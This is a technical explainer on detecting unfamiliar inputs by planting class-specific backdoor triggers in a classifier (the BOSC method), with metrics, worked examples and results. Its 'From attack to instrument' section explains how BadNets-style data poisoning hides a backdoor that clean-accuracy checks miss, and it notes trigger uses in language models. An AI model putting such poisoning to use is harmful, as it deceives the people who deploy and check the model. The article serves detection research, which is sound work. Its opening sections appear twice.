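# Planting a signal in a classifier's training so that its confidence reveals unfamiliar inputs, and the cost in clean accuracy

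## What a planted signal for unfamiliar inputs is

A planted signal for unfamiliar inputs is a pattern that shifts a classifier's output in a known way when the input resembles the classifier's training data. The operator lays the pattern over an input and looks for the shift. If the shift doesn't appear, the input is probably unlike the training data, and the operator can discard the classifier's answer or pass the case to a person.

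A classifier is a program that assigns each input, here usually an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same source and classes as the training data. Any other input is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, and in most experiments it belongs to a class that was absent from training. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two cases where the difference matters. A diagnostic system can misdiagnose a patient whose disease was missing from its training data, and a self-driving car in an unknown situation should hand control back to a human. Both systems need a warning that an input is unfamiliar, but an ordinary classifier has no output for one.

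### How weak evidence becomes high confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add up to one. The largest of them is the classifier's confidence in the simplest sense of the word.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and receives a photo of a cat, then a photo of a truck.

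| Input | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo, logits | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat photo, probabilities | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Truck photo, logits | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Truck photo, probabilities | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The truck's logits are all low, so the network has found little evidence for any class. Softmax still gives "cat" almost 94%, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 100 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) points out that softmax also has no way to return "none of the known classes". The probabilities of the known classes must therefore sum to 1, and they need not be spread evenly.

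Some other scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The free-energy score, log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), is about 6.0 for the cat photo and −0.9 for the truck. This gap is much wider than the one between the softmax confidences of 97.6% and 93.6%, but I chose the logits to illustrate the difference, and real ones show it less clearly.

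## What a planted signal for unfamiliar inputs is

A planted signal for unfamiliar inputs is a pattern that shifts a classifier's output in a known way when the input resembles the classifier's training data. The operator lays the pattern over an input and looks for the shift. If the shift doesn't appear, the input is probably unlike the training data, and the operator can discard the classifier's answer or pass the case to a person.

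A classifier is a program that assigns each input, here usually an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers call an input in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same source and classes as the training data. Any other input is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, and in most experiments it belongs to a class that was absent from training. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two cases where the difference matters. A diagnostic system can misdiagnose a patient whose disease was missing from its training data, and a self-driving car in an unknown situation should hand control back to a human. Both systems need a warning that the input is unfamiliar, but an ordinary classifier has no output for one.

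### How weak evidence becomes high confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of the K classes into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. The probabilities are positive and add up to one. In its simplest sense, the classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

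Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photo of a cat, then a photo of a truck.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo, logits | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat photo, probabilities | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Truck photo, logits | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Truck photo, probabilities | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The truck's logits are all low, so the network has found little evidence for any class. Softmax still gives "cat" almost 94%, because it depends only on the gaps between logits, not their overall level. Adding 100 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. Softmax also can't return "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. The probabilities of the known classes must sum to 1, and nothing makes them spread out evenly.

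Other scores use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The free-energy score, the logarithm of the sum in the formula above, is about 6.0 for the cat photo and −0.9 for the truck. Real logits rarely separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs this clearly.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, scaling up almost any input pushes softmax confidence toward 100%. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with a step that sets negative values to zero. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between the top logit and the others grow in proportion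 to α. The proof assumes only that no two classes share the same linear function in that region.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely. But the same paper also reports confidence on real pictures. Its network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on familiar test images and 0.800 on photos of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A later reply, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that a specially built extra class removes the unlimited confidence, because it dominates the original classes far from the training data.

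### Accepting or rejecting an input

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs would be harmless if confidence on familiar inputs were reliably higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) built the standard baseline on this observation in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the maximum softmax probability as a detection score, accepting an input if its score reaches a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. In the example above, a threshold of 95% would accept the cat and reject the truck.

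The baseline paper's results show why a misleading probability can still be a useful score. Its handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability. But a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The ranking got worse as the unfamiliar material became more like the familiar. A program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text gave that text a higher score than weblog text only 61% of the time, not much better than chance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the baseline paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as still hard to beat five years later.

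When the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising the threshold rejects more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones. Researchers summarise this trade-off with several measures, and a detector can do well on one and poorly on another.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. If four familiar images score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.94, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, the familiar image scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50% on average.

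FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. When Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against house numbers, its confidence gave an AUROC of 85% but an FPR95 of 78%.

Neither measure checks whether the classifier labels the accepted images correctly. Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate, or OSCR, to cover both jobs at once. ("Open-set" means that inputs from unknown classes may turn up.) For each threshold they compute two numbers:

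- the correct classification rate, which is the share of all familiar inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly
- the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts

In the example with eight images, a threshold of 0.80 accepts three of the four familiar images and one of the four unfamiliar ones. If the classifier has mislabelled the familiar image that scored 0.90, the correct classification rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 25%. The OSCR curve plots one rate against the other at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, the system accepts every image, so the correct classification rate equals clean accuracy, the share of ordinary familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A method that improves detection but reduces clean accuracy therefore lowers the curve at that end.

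Many papers summarize the curve by the area beneath it. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) also use this area in *GHOST*, but warn that it averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system uses only one. Dhamija and colleagues gave an ordinary digit classifier characters from the Devanagari script. With the threshold set to let through 10% of the characters, the classifier accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. That fell to 8% when the threshold let through 1% of the characters, and to zero at 0.1%. Overconfidence can also cut the curve short. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) describes methods that give so many inputs a score of 1 that no threshold yields a low false positive rate.

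### Which side counts as positive

Papers define "false positive" in different ways, so readers comparing figures across papers need to check which definition each one uses. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the familiar inputs are the positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar. Other papers treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positives, because the detector is meant to find them, so a false positive is a familiar input wrongly rejected. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that papers cite one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation.

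AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, provided the scores change sign along with the labels, but FPR95 can differ. For example, a detector might score 90 of 100 familiar inputs above all 100 unfamiliar ones and the other 10 below them all. If familiar inputs are the positive class, accepting 95 of them requires a threshold so low that every unfamiliar input is accepted too, so FPR95 is 100%. If unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, the detector can catch 95 of them while wrongly rejecting only 10 familiar ones, so FPR95 is 10%.

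The label "positive" doesn't always show which inputs set the FPR95 threshold. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls unfamiliar inputs the positives but sets the threshold using the familiar ones.

*BOSC* (Wang, Tondi and Barni, 2024), the main work on planted triggers for this purpose, also counts unfamiliar inputs as positive and carries that choice into its written definition of OSCR. Both axes then describe familiar images, with one showing the share rejected and the other the share accepted and correctly labelled. Those two shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the area under the curve couldn't exceed 50%. *BOSC* reports an average area of 93%, so Wang, Tondi and Barni presumably computed the curve in the original way and made the mistake only in the written formula.

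### From attack to instrument

In computer security, a trigger is a chosen pattern laid over an input, and a backdoor is the trained link between that pattern and a fixed response. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer can add a trigger to some of the training images, give those images false labels and train on them together with the unaltered images. The network then works normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. In the paper's example, a street-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

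They explain why this is possible by picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The customer would notice an added network, but the attacker can train a single network to perform both functions. In their traffic-sign tests, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%, so a customer who checked only that accuracy would have had little reason to suspect it.

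The builder of a model can use the same technique openly. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) made an early proposal to plant a backdoor as a mark of ownership. The owner presents the secret triggers, and the network's odd answers identify the network as theirs. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects further uses in language models, such as triggers that switch a model into a mode that refuses harmful requests or unlock answers reserved for authorised staff. It describes all of these uses with one rule. The model follows the special behaviour its builder chose when it detects the trigger, and behaves as usual otherwise.

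In that scheme, the special behaviour switches on when the trigger is present. A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs a reaction that depends on both the trigger and the image underneath. Wang, Tondi and Barni train for this with class-specific triggers. When a familiar image carries the trigger of its own class, the network should assign it to an extra output, the backdoor class. An image from an unknown class has no matching trigger, so they expect no reaction whichever trigger they try. They accept an image only if the reaction is stronger than a set threshold.

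This expectation is plausible but not guaranteed. Training teaches the network how to respond to the trigger on familiar images but doesn't determine how it responds on unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence can be high on unfamiliar images for the same reason. The reaction will appear where it should be absent if the network learns to react to the trigger almost regardless of the image, or if an unfamiliar image shares enough features with a known class. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

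Three designs are worth comparing. In the first, the builder trains the network to react to chosen trigger patterns, and the network's weights store this backdoor. In the second, the operator of a finished model adds a single learned pattern to every test input to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores. In the third, the builder uses no trigger and trains the classifier to signal unfamiliarity directly, for example by giving low confidence on sample outliers.

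*Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the pattern for a finished model and calls it a watermark, although it has nothing to do with ownership. The method leaves the network's weights unchanged, so strictly speaking it plants nothing in the model. It belongs in the comparison because it also relies on a fixed pattern on the input and a response that should be stronger when the input is familiar. *Proactive Schemes* (Asnani, Yin and Liu, 2026), a survey of signals added to inputs for useful purposes, likewise treats patterns learned together with a model and patterns learned separately as two branches of one family.

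## How to train and read one trigger per class

Wang and colleagues designed *BOSC* to identify the kind of generator that made a synthetic image. Its classes are generator architectures, such as StyleGAN2, which produces photorealistic faces, and latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. An unfamiliar image is one from an architecture absent from training. New architectures appear all the time, so such a classifier soon receives unfamiliar images. The procedure isn't specific to generators, though, and a builder could apply it to photos of cats and trucks.

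### Matching and mismatched triggers

The builder starts with N classes and chooses a trigger image for each. The triggers in *BOSC* are cartoons, and each one covers the whole picture faintly, like a reflection in a window. If x is the original image and tₖ is the trigger of class k, the blended image is

x′ = (1 − α)x + αtₖ

The formula applies to every pixel, and α sets the strength of the trigger. With α = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. The cartoon can be visible because the builder of a detector, unlike an attacker, doesn't need to hide the trigger.

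The network has N + 1 outputs, one for each class and one for the backdoor class. The label of a training image depends on whether it carries a trigger and whether that trigger belongs to the image's own class:

| Training image | Label |
|---|---|
| Class 2, no trigger | 2 |
| Class 2 with the trigger of class 2 (matching) | N + 1 |
| Class 2 with the trigger of any other class (mismatched) | 2 |

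If the builder used only matching triggers, every training image with a cartoon on it would have the label N + 1. The network could then get all of them right by detecting cartoons and ignoring the picture underneath. It would react just as strongly to a cartoon on an unfamiliar image, so the signal couldn't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Mismatched triggers block this shortcut. *BOSC* uses matching and mismatched triggers equally often, so an image with the trigger of class 2 belongs to the backdoor class only half the time. To do better than chance, the network has to use the features of the image as well. Mismatched triggers alone wouldn't work either, because no image would have the label N + 1 and the network would learn to ignore the triggers.

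This also explains why each class needs its own trigger. If all classes shared one, every familiar image with it would belong to the backdoor class. Only unfamiliar images could then serve as examples where the trigger should cause no reaction, and the builder has none. With separate triggers, the builder can make such examples from familiar images by putting the trigger of class 2 on an image of class 1. That image stands in for an unfamiliar image with the same trigger, and the method depends on how good a substitute it is.

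### The training loss

Because the builder controls the training, Wang and colleagues add the triggers as it runs, whereas an attacker who poisons a dataset usually has to alter the images beforehand. The network trains on batches, small sets of images that each produce one update of its weights. The researchers add matching triggers to a random tenth of each batch and mismatched triggers to another random tenth. The same image can therefore appear without a trigger in one pass through the data, with its own class's trigger in the next, and with another class's trigger later.

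Training then reduces a loss with three parts:

L = Σ ℓ(x, y) over clean images
 + λ₁ Σ ℓ(x, N + 1) over images with a matching trigger
 + λ₂ Σ ℓ(x, y) over images with a mismatched trigger

Here y is the true class and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the desired label. The cross-entropy is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The first sum trains ordinary classification. The second trains the network to react to a matching trigger, and the third penalises it when a mismatched trigger changes its answer.

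| Setting | Value in *BOSC* |
|---|---|
| Trigger strength α | 0.1 |
| Share of each batch with a matching trigger | 0.1 |
| Share of each batch with a mismatched trigger | 0.1 |
| Loss weights λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.1 each |
| Batch size | 32 images |
| Training images per class | 16,000 |
| Passes through the data | 15 |
| Network | EfficientNet-B4, with inputs of 384 × 384 pixels |

A tenth of a 32-image batch is about three images, so a batch must contain about three images with matching triggers, three with mismatched ones and 26 with none. The loss weights reduce the triggers' influence further. At a weight of 0.1, the six triggered images together count as 0.6 of a clean image, or about 2% of the batch's total weight. Training is therefore mostly ordinary classification, which may be why clean accuracy hardly changed in the generator experiments.

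Wang and colleagues also alter about a tenth of the clean images, adding a faint picture from another class at a strength of 0.15 and keeping the original label. They adapted this step from mixup, which normally blends the labels too, and say it is meant to improve generalization and robustness to image processing. It may also sharpen the reaction to triggers, because a network that responded to any faint overlay, not just the cartoons used as triggers, would misclassify these images.

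### Reading the matrix

At test time the operator doesn't know the class of the image, and so doesn't know which trigger ought to match. *BOSC* therefore tries them all:

1. Run the clean image through the network and take the class with the highest output, leaving out the backdoor class. This is the tentative prediction, y*.
2. Blend each of the N triggers into a separate copy of the image and run every copy through the network.
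3. Collect the logits in a matrix M with N rows and N + 1 columns. The entry M(i, j) is the logit of output j when the image carries trigger i.
4. Compute the detection score from the matrix.
5. Accept the tentative prediction if the score exceeds a threshold, and reject the image otherwise.

The detection score is

ξ = [M(1, y*) + M(2, y*) + … + M(N, y*)] / N + M(y*, N + 1)

The first term is the average logit of the predicted class over all the triggers. The second is the logit of the backdoor class when the image carries the predicted class's own trigger. Because the score uses logits, it keeps the overall level of evidence that softmax discards. (The algorithm listing in *BOSC* fills the matrix from a function that the paper defines as the softmax output, but the text and the published examples use logits. Anyone rebuilding the method should do the same.)

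Here is an invented example with three classes, in which the classifier predicts class 2 for both images.

| Image | Trigger added | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Backdoor class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| Familiar | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Familiar | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

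On the familiar image, the classifier still predicts class 2 by a wide margin with trigger 1 or 3, but predicts the backdoor class with trigger 2. The image's score is (8 + 4 + 7)/3 + 9 = 15.33. No trigger has a strong effect on the classifier's output for the unfamiliar image, and its score is (3 + 4 + 2)/3 + 2 = 5. A threshold of 10 would accept the first image and reject the second.

Wang and colleagues also considered two simpler scores. One is the backdoor logit by itself, M(y*, N + 1), which is 9 for the familiar image and 2 for the unfamiliar one. The other is the largest entry in the matrix, which is 9 for the familiar image and 4 for the unfamiliar one. They expected the largest entry to be a weaker score because an unfamiliar image can still get a high class logit under a trigger that doesn't match. The combined score detected unfamiliar images best in their tests.

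Because the combined score is a sum, a high value in one term can make up for a low value in the other. An unfamiliar image whose class 2 logit was 12 in every row would pass the threshold of 10 even if its backdoor logit were zero. To that extent, the score is an ordinary confidence score averaged over N slightly altered copies of the image.

A matrix from an actual experiment shows roughly how much each term contributes. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Detection and Attribution of AI-generated Images in the Wild* (2024), which contains the *BOSC* work, gives the logits for one familiar and one unfamiliar image in an experiment with five classes. The familiar image belongs to class 1. Under the four mismatched triggers, its class 1 logit stays between 13.70 and 15.65. Under its own trigger, that logit drops to 1.04 and the backdoor logit rises to 8.59. The score is 11.60 + 8.59, or about 20.2.

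If trigger 1 had affected this image no more than the other triggers did, the score would have been about 15.1. The reaction therefore added about 5 points, and the rest came from the ordinary evidence for class 1. The gain is smaller than the backdoor logit of 8.59 because a matching trigger also lowers the predicted class's logit in its own row, which reduces the average in the first term.

Adding the trigger at test time also keeps it intact. Compression or blurring may already have weakened the traces of the image's generator, but the operator adds the trigger afterwards. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the method should tolerate image processing. The protection is only partial, because the classifier's reaction also depends on the image's class features, which are as degraded as they would be for any other classifier.

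### The cost of trying every trigger

The test takes N + 1 forward passes (complete runs of the network), where an ordinary classifier needs one. It takes 6 passes for the five generator architectures and 12 for the eleven types of face editing in the second set of *BOSC* experiments. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,001 passes per image, which would take about ten seconds if run one after another at 10 milliseconds each. A graphics processor can run many passes at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

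The combined score uses only 1,001 of the 1,001,000 logits in such a matrix, but the operator still has to run every triggered copy, because each one supplies an entry in the predicted class's column. The operator could skip the clean image, though this saves only one pass. Wang and colleagues found that adding up each class's column and choosing the largest total gives almost the same predictions.

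Using the backdoor logit alone would save far more computation. It takes two forward passes however many classes there are, one on the clean image to find the predicted class and one on a copy with that class's trigger. An operator could also average the predicted class's logit over a small random sample of mismatched triggers, which would keep some of the benefit of the first term.

Training also gets harder with more classes. Five classes allow 20 mismatched pairings of an image class with a trigger, and with the *BOSC* settings, the network trains on about 6,000 examples of each. A thousand classes allow 999,000 such pairings, and with the same number of images per class, each pairing would get about 24 examples. The builder would also need 1,000 cartoons that the network can distinguish at 10% strength. The network might well generalize from some pairings to others, but experiments with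 five and eleven classes can't show whether it would with a thousand.

### Whether an unfamiliar image can match a trigger

Wang and colleagues assume that a network will never predict the backdoor class for an unfamiliar image. But because every training image belongs to a known class, a network could learn all the training labels perfectly and still violate this assumption. The table shows three conditions under which a network might react to the trigger of class k. All three give the correct label for every training image, but they give different results on an unfamiliar image that the classifier assigns to class 2.

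| The network reacts to trigger k if… | Familiar image of class 2 | Unfamiliar image predicted as class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the image has the features of class k | reacts to trigger 2 only | no reaction |
| class k is its best guess for the image | reacts to trigger 2 only | reacts to trigger 2 only |
| the image doesn't look like any other known class | reacts to trigger 2 only | reacts to every trigger |

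*BOSC* requires something close to the condition in the top row. The network might naturally learn to react whenever class k is its best guess, since it has to work out a best guess anyway. That would defeat the method, because the network would then react to triggers in the same way on familiar and unfamiliar images.

Adding the trigger task may not force the network to learn a stricter description of each class. The network can separate a class 2 image with trigger 2 from a class 1 image with trigger 2 using only the features that distinguish class 2 from class 1. Ordinary classification already relies on those features, and an unfamiliar image may also have them.

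The premise could still hold because real networks don't follow such clean rules. Their reactions to the trigger vary in strength, and the method only needs the reaction to be weaker on unfamiliar images. If the backdoor logit grows with the evidence for class k, an image with weak evidence for every class should produce a small logit. This is plausible for generator architectures, since an unknown generator should leave statistical traces that fit none of the known classes well.

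Wang's matrix for the unfamiliar image has some evidence for both sides:

| Trigger added | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Backdoor class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.41 | 4.18 | 5.48 | −1.58 | −3.29 | −1.37 |
| 2 | −3.48 | −1.87 | 5.96 | −0.37 | −2.01 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −4.20 | 5.39 | −1.59 | −0.64 | −3.28 | 3.32 |
| 4 | −3.06 | 5.34 | 4.14 | −4.23 | −2.63 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.54 | 3.85 | 0.60 | −4.40 | −1.69 |

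The backdoor class doesn't have the highest value in any row, as expected from the premise. The image scores about 4.3 if the tentative prediction is class 2 and about 6.9 if it is class 3, both far below the familiar image's 20.2.

Trigger 3 still has a clear effect. It lowers the class 3 logit to −1.59, compared with 3.85 to 5.96 under the other triggers, and raises the backdoor logit to 3.32. This resembles a weak version of the reaction on a familiar image. The rise in the backdoor logit could be noise, since a mismatched trigger raised it to 2.93 on the familiar image. The drop in the class 3 logit is less likely to be noise, and trigger 2 lowers the class 2 logit by a similar amount.

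The labelling scheme may explain this. During training, an image with trigger 3 is labelled as the backdoor class or as one of the other classes, but never as class 3. The network can therefore learn that trigger 3 rules out class 3 whatever the picture shows, and this part of the reaction should carry over to unfamiliar images. The matrix is consistent with this explanation, since classes 2, 3, 4 and 5 each have their lowest logit in the row for their own trigger.

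In this example, ruling out one class did no harm because the image resembled classes 2 and 3 about equally. When trigger 3 suppressed class 3, the classifier predicted class 2. If an unfamiliar image resembled only one known class, suppressing that class would leave no strong alternative, and the classifier would be more likely to predict the backdoor class.

Research on backdoor attacks gives some indirect evidence that trained reactions carry over poorly to new classes. Voth et al. (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoors designed for a fixed list of classes worked in basic classification but did poorly in open-set face recognition. This is encouraging for *BOSC*, which needs the reaction to fade outside the known classes. But they also introduced a new training loss to help such systems learn backdoors, so the weak transfer may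 come from how the earlier backdoors were trained rather than from a general property of triggers.

### Inputs that should strain the method

The most obvious risk is an unfamiliar class closely related to a known one. In two of the three *BOSC* splits of the generators, StyleGAN2 is a training class and its successor, StyleGAN3, is among the unfamiliar architectures. If the two leave similar traces, the classifier could react strongly to the StyleGAN2 trigger on StyleGAN3 images.

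When an image has very little detail, such as a photo of a blank wall, the cartoon that the operator blends in supplies nearly all the structure, and the network might react to the cartoon alone. An image that already contains a similar cartoon could also set off a partial reaction before the operator adds anything.

Wang and colleagues chose cartoons as triggers because a cartoon's features should differ from the ones that identify a generator. Generator traces are subtle statistical patterns, so a cartoon's outlines are unlikely to resemble them. A classifier of animals or vehicles, however, might confuse those outlines with the shapes that define its classes. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that different tasks may need different triggers, and they leave the search for better ones to future work.

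A wrongly accepted image can produce several patterns in the matrix. The rows below are invented and again use three classes, a predicted class of 2 and a threshold of 10. Each row lists the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3, followed by the logit for the backdoor class.

| Why the unfamiliar image passes | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It resembles class 2 | [2, 6, 1, 0] | [0, 3, 1, 7] | [1, 6, 2, 1] | 12 |
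| The network reacts to any trigger | [1, 2, 0, 7] | [1, 1, 1, 9] | [0, 3, 1, 8] | 11 |
| The network is overconfident in class 2 | [0, 12, 1, 0] | [1, 11, 0, −1] | [0, 13, 1, 0] | 11 |

A network that reacts to any trigger produces a high backdoor logit in every row. This is easy to see in the full matrix but not in the combined score, which uses only one of those logits. Subtracting the average backdoor logit under the mismatched triggers would lower the score from 11 to 3.5, while raising the score of the familiar image in the earlier example from 15.33 to 15.83.

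Overconfidence in class 2 is also visible, because class 2 still wins under its own trigger. The operator could require the backdoor class to win that row, but this stricter rule would reject any familiar image whose reaction was too weak to put the backdoor class ahead.

Such checks would miss the image that resembles class 2, because its matrix has the same pattern as a familiar image's. A higher threshold might exclude it, but would also reject more of the familiar images that have modest scores. Wang accepts that some such risk always remains when a classifier is trained without information about the unknown classes.

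## What the class-trigger experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, both with pictures of faces. In the attribution task, the network classifies generated faces by the architecture that produced them. In the face-editing task, it classifies photos by the change an editing program made, such as adding a smile or a mohawk.

The attribution task uses ten image-generating architectures. Six are GANs, which train an image generator against a second network trained to detect generated images. Three are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, and one is a transformer, which builds an image piece by piece. In each of three splits, five architectures are the known classes and the other five appear only in the test. With 2,000 test images per architecture, each split has 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images.

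The most informative comparison is with the same network, EfficientNet-B4, trained without triggers. This baseline has only the five ordinary outputs, and its detection score is the highest logit on the clean image.

| Attribution split | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, triggers | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 100% | 100% | 82.62% | 95.31% |
| S2 | 100% | 99.95% | 73.10% | 95.43% |
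| S3 | 99.99% | 99.96% | 65.99% | 90.00% |
| Mean | 99.99% | 99.97% | 73.90% | 93.58% |

Under the baseline, a random unfamiliar image outranks a random familiar one about 26% of the time. With triggers this falls to about 6%, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The mean area under the OSCR curve rises from 73.88% to 93.57%. (The main results table in *BOSC* gives 93.42%, but its three splits average 93.57%, and the paper's table on mixup has that figure too.)

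Both networks had their lowest AUROC on split S3. This is surprising because its known classes are all GANs and four of its five unfamiliar architectures aren't, which might be expected to make it the easiest split. Splits S1 and S2 looked harder, because their known classes include StyleGAN2 and their unfamiliar ones include the closely related StyleGAN3. The paper doesn't report separate figures for each unfamiliar architecture, but the averages imply an AUROC of at least 76% on StyleGAN3. That minimum assumes the network separated the other four architectures perfectly, since StyleGAN3 supplies a fifth of the unfamiliar images.

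### A smaller gain and a small cost on face edits

Accuracy on the attribution task is near 100%, which makes it a weak test of how much the triggers reduce clean accuracy. If the classes are very easy to tell apart, a network can learn a second task and still label everything correctly. On the harder face-editing task, the triggers do reduce clean accuracy.

The images come from 5,992 portraits in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photos. Two programs make 18 kinds of edits to the portraits, and each kind is a class. The edits include making the face older or younger, changing the hairstyle, and making the person look like Taylor Swift or Donald Trump. A nineteenth class holds portraits that a generator has reconstructed without any edit. Each split has 11 known classes and 8 unfamiliar ones, with 4,400 portraits for training and 1,592 for testing.

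| Face-editing split | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, triggers | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.21% | 96.65% | 87.85% | 92.13% |
| F2 | 97.91% | 97.28% | 88.22% | 91.62% |
| F3 | 95.09% | 94.50% | 86.10% | 88.43% |
| Mean | 96.74% | 96.14% | 87.39% | 90.73% |

(Wang and colleagues print the mean accuracy with triggers as 96.16%.)

Accuracy fell in all three splits, by 0.56, 0.63 and 0.59 percentage points. In each test, the classifier mislabelled about 100 more of the 17,512 familiar images, an 18% increase in errors. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be chance. The three splits also share many classes and photos, so they are not independent tests. Still, three falls of nearly the same size look more like a real effect than chance.

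The better rejection outweighed this loss on average, and the area under the OSCR curve rose from 85.94% to 88.75%. But that area averages over all thresholds, and an operator who accepts almost every image would get more wrong labels with triggers than without them.

The AUROC gain was only 3 points here, compared with 20 on attribution. One reason is that the baseline was already much better at this task, which left less room for improvement. Another is that, at the same settings, the network gets only about 660 training examples of each mismatched pairing of a class and a trigger, compared with 6,000 in the attribution task.

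The gain may also depend on how similar the unfamiliar classes are to the known ones. In F1, all six edits that turn the person into a celebrity are unfamiliar, so no known class is of that type. In F3, hairstyles appear on both sides, with mohawks and bowl cuts among the known classes and afros and bobs among the unfamiliar ones. The gain was 4.3 points in F1 and 2.3 in F3. This fits the concern that an unfamiliar image resembling a known class will set off that class's trigger, but two splits are weak evidence, and the attribution split S3 is evidence against it.

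Wang and colleagues don't report FPR95, so none of these figures shows how many unfamiliar images would get past a working threshold. AUROC can't replace FPR95, because an AUROC of 93.58% is mathematically compatible with an FPR95 anywhere from about 1.5% to 100%.

### How much the triggers themselves contribute

The trigger method changes both the training of the network and the way the operator reads it. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects, at least in part, by trying several detection scores on the same trigger-trained networks. Wang's thesis gives the exact values:

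| Detection score | Triggers added at test time? | Mean AUROC, attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | no | 80.27% |
| Highest logit | no | 81.65% |
| Highest logit anywhere in the matrix | yes | 87.96% |
| Backdoor logit under the predicted class's trigger | yes | 91.24% |
| Combined score | yes | 93.58% |

The baseline's 73.90% and the table's 81.65% are directly comparable because both use the highest logit on a clean image. The new training therefore adds about 8 points without any trigger on the test images. Adding the triggers and using the combined score raises the result by another 12 points.

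The backdoor logit's AUROC of 91.24% is good evidence that the planted reaction carries information. By itself, the logit beats the best score that ignores the triggers by almost 10 points. It also takes much less computation, and its AUROC is only 2.3 points below the combined score's.

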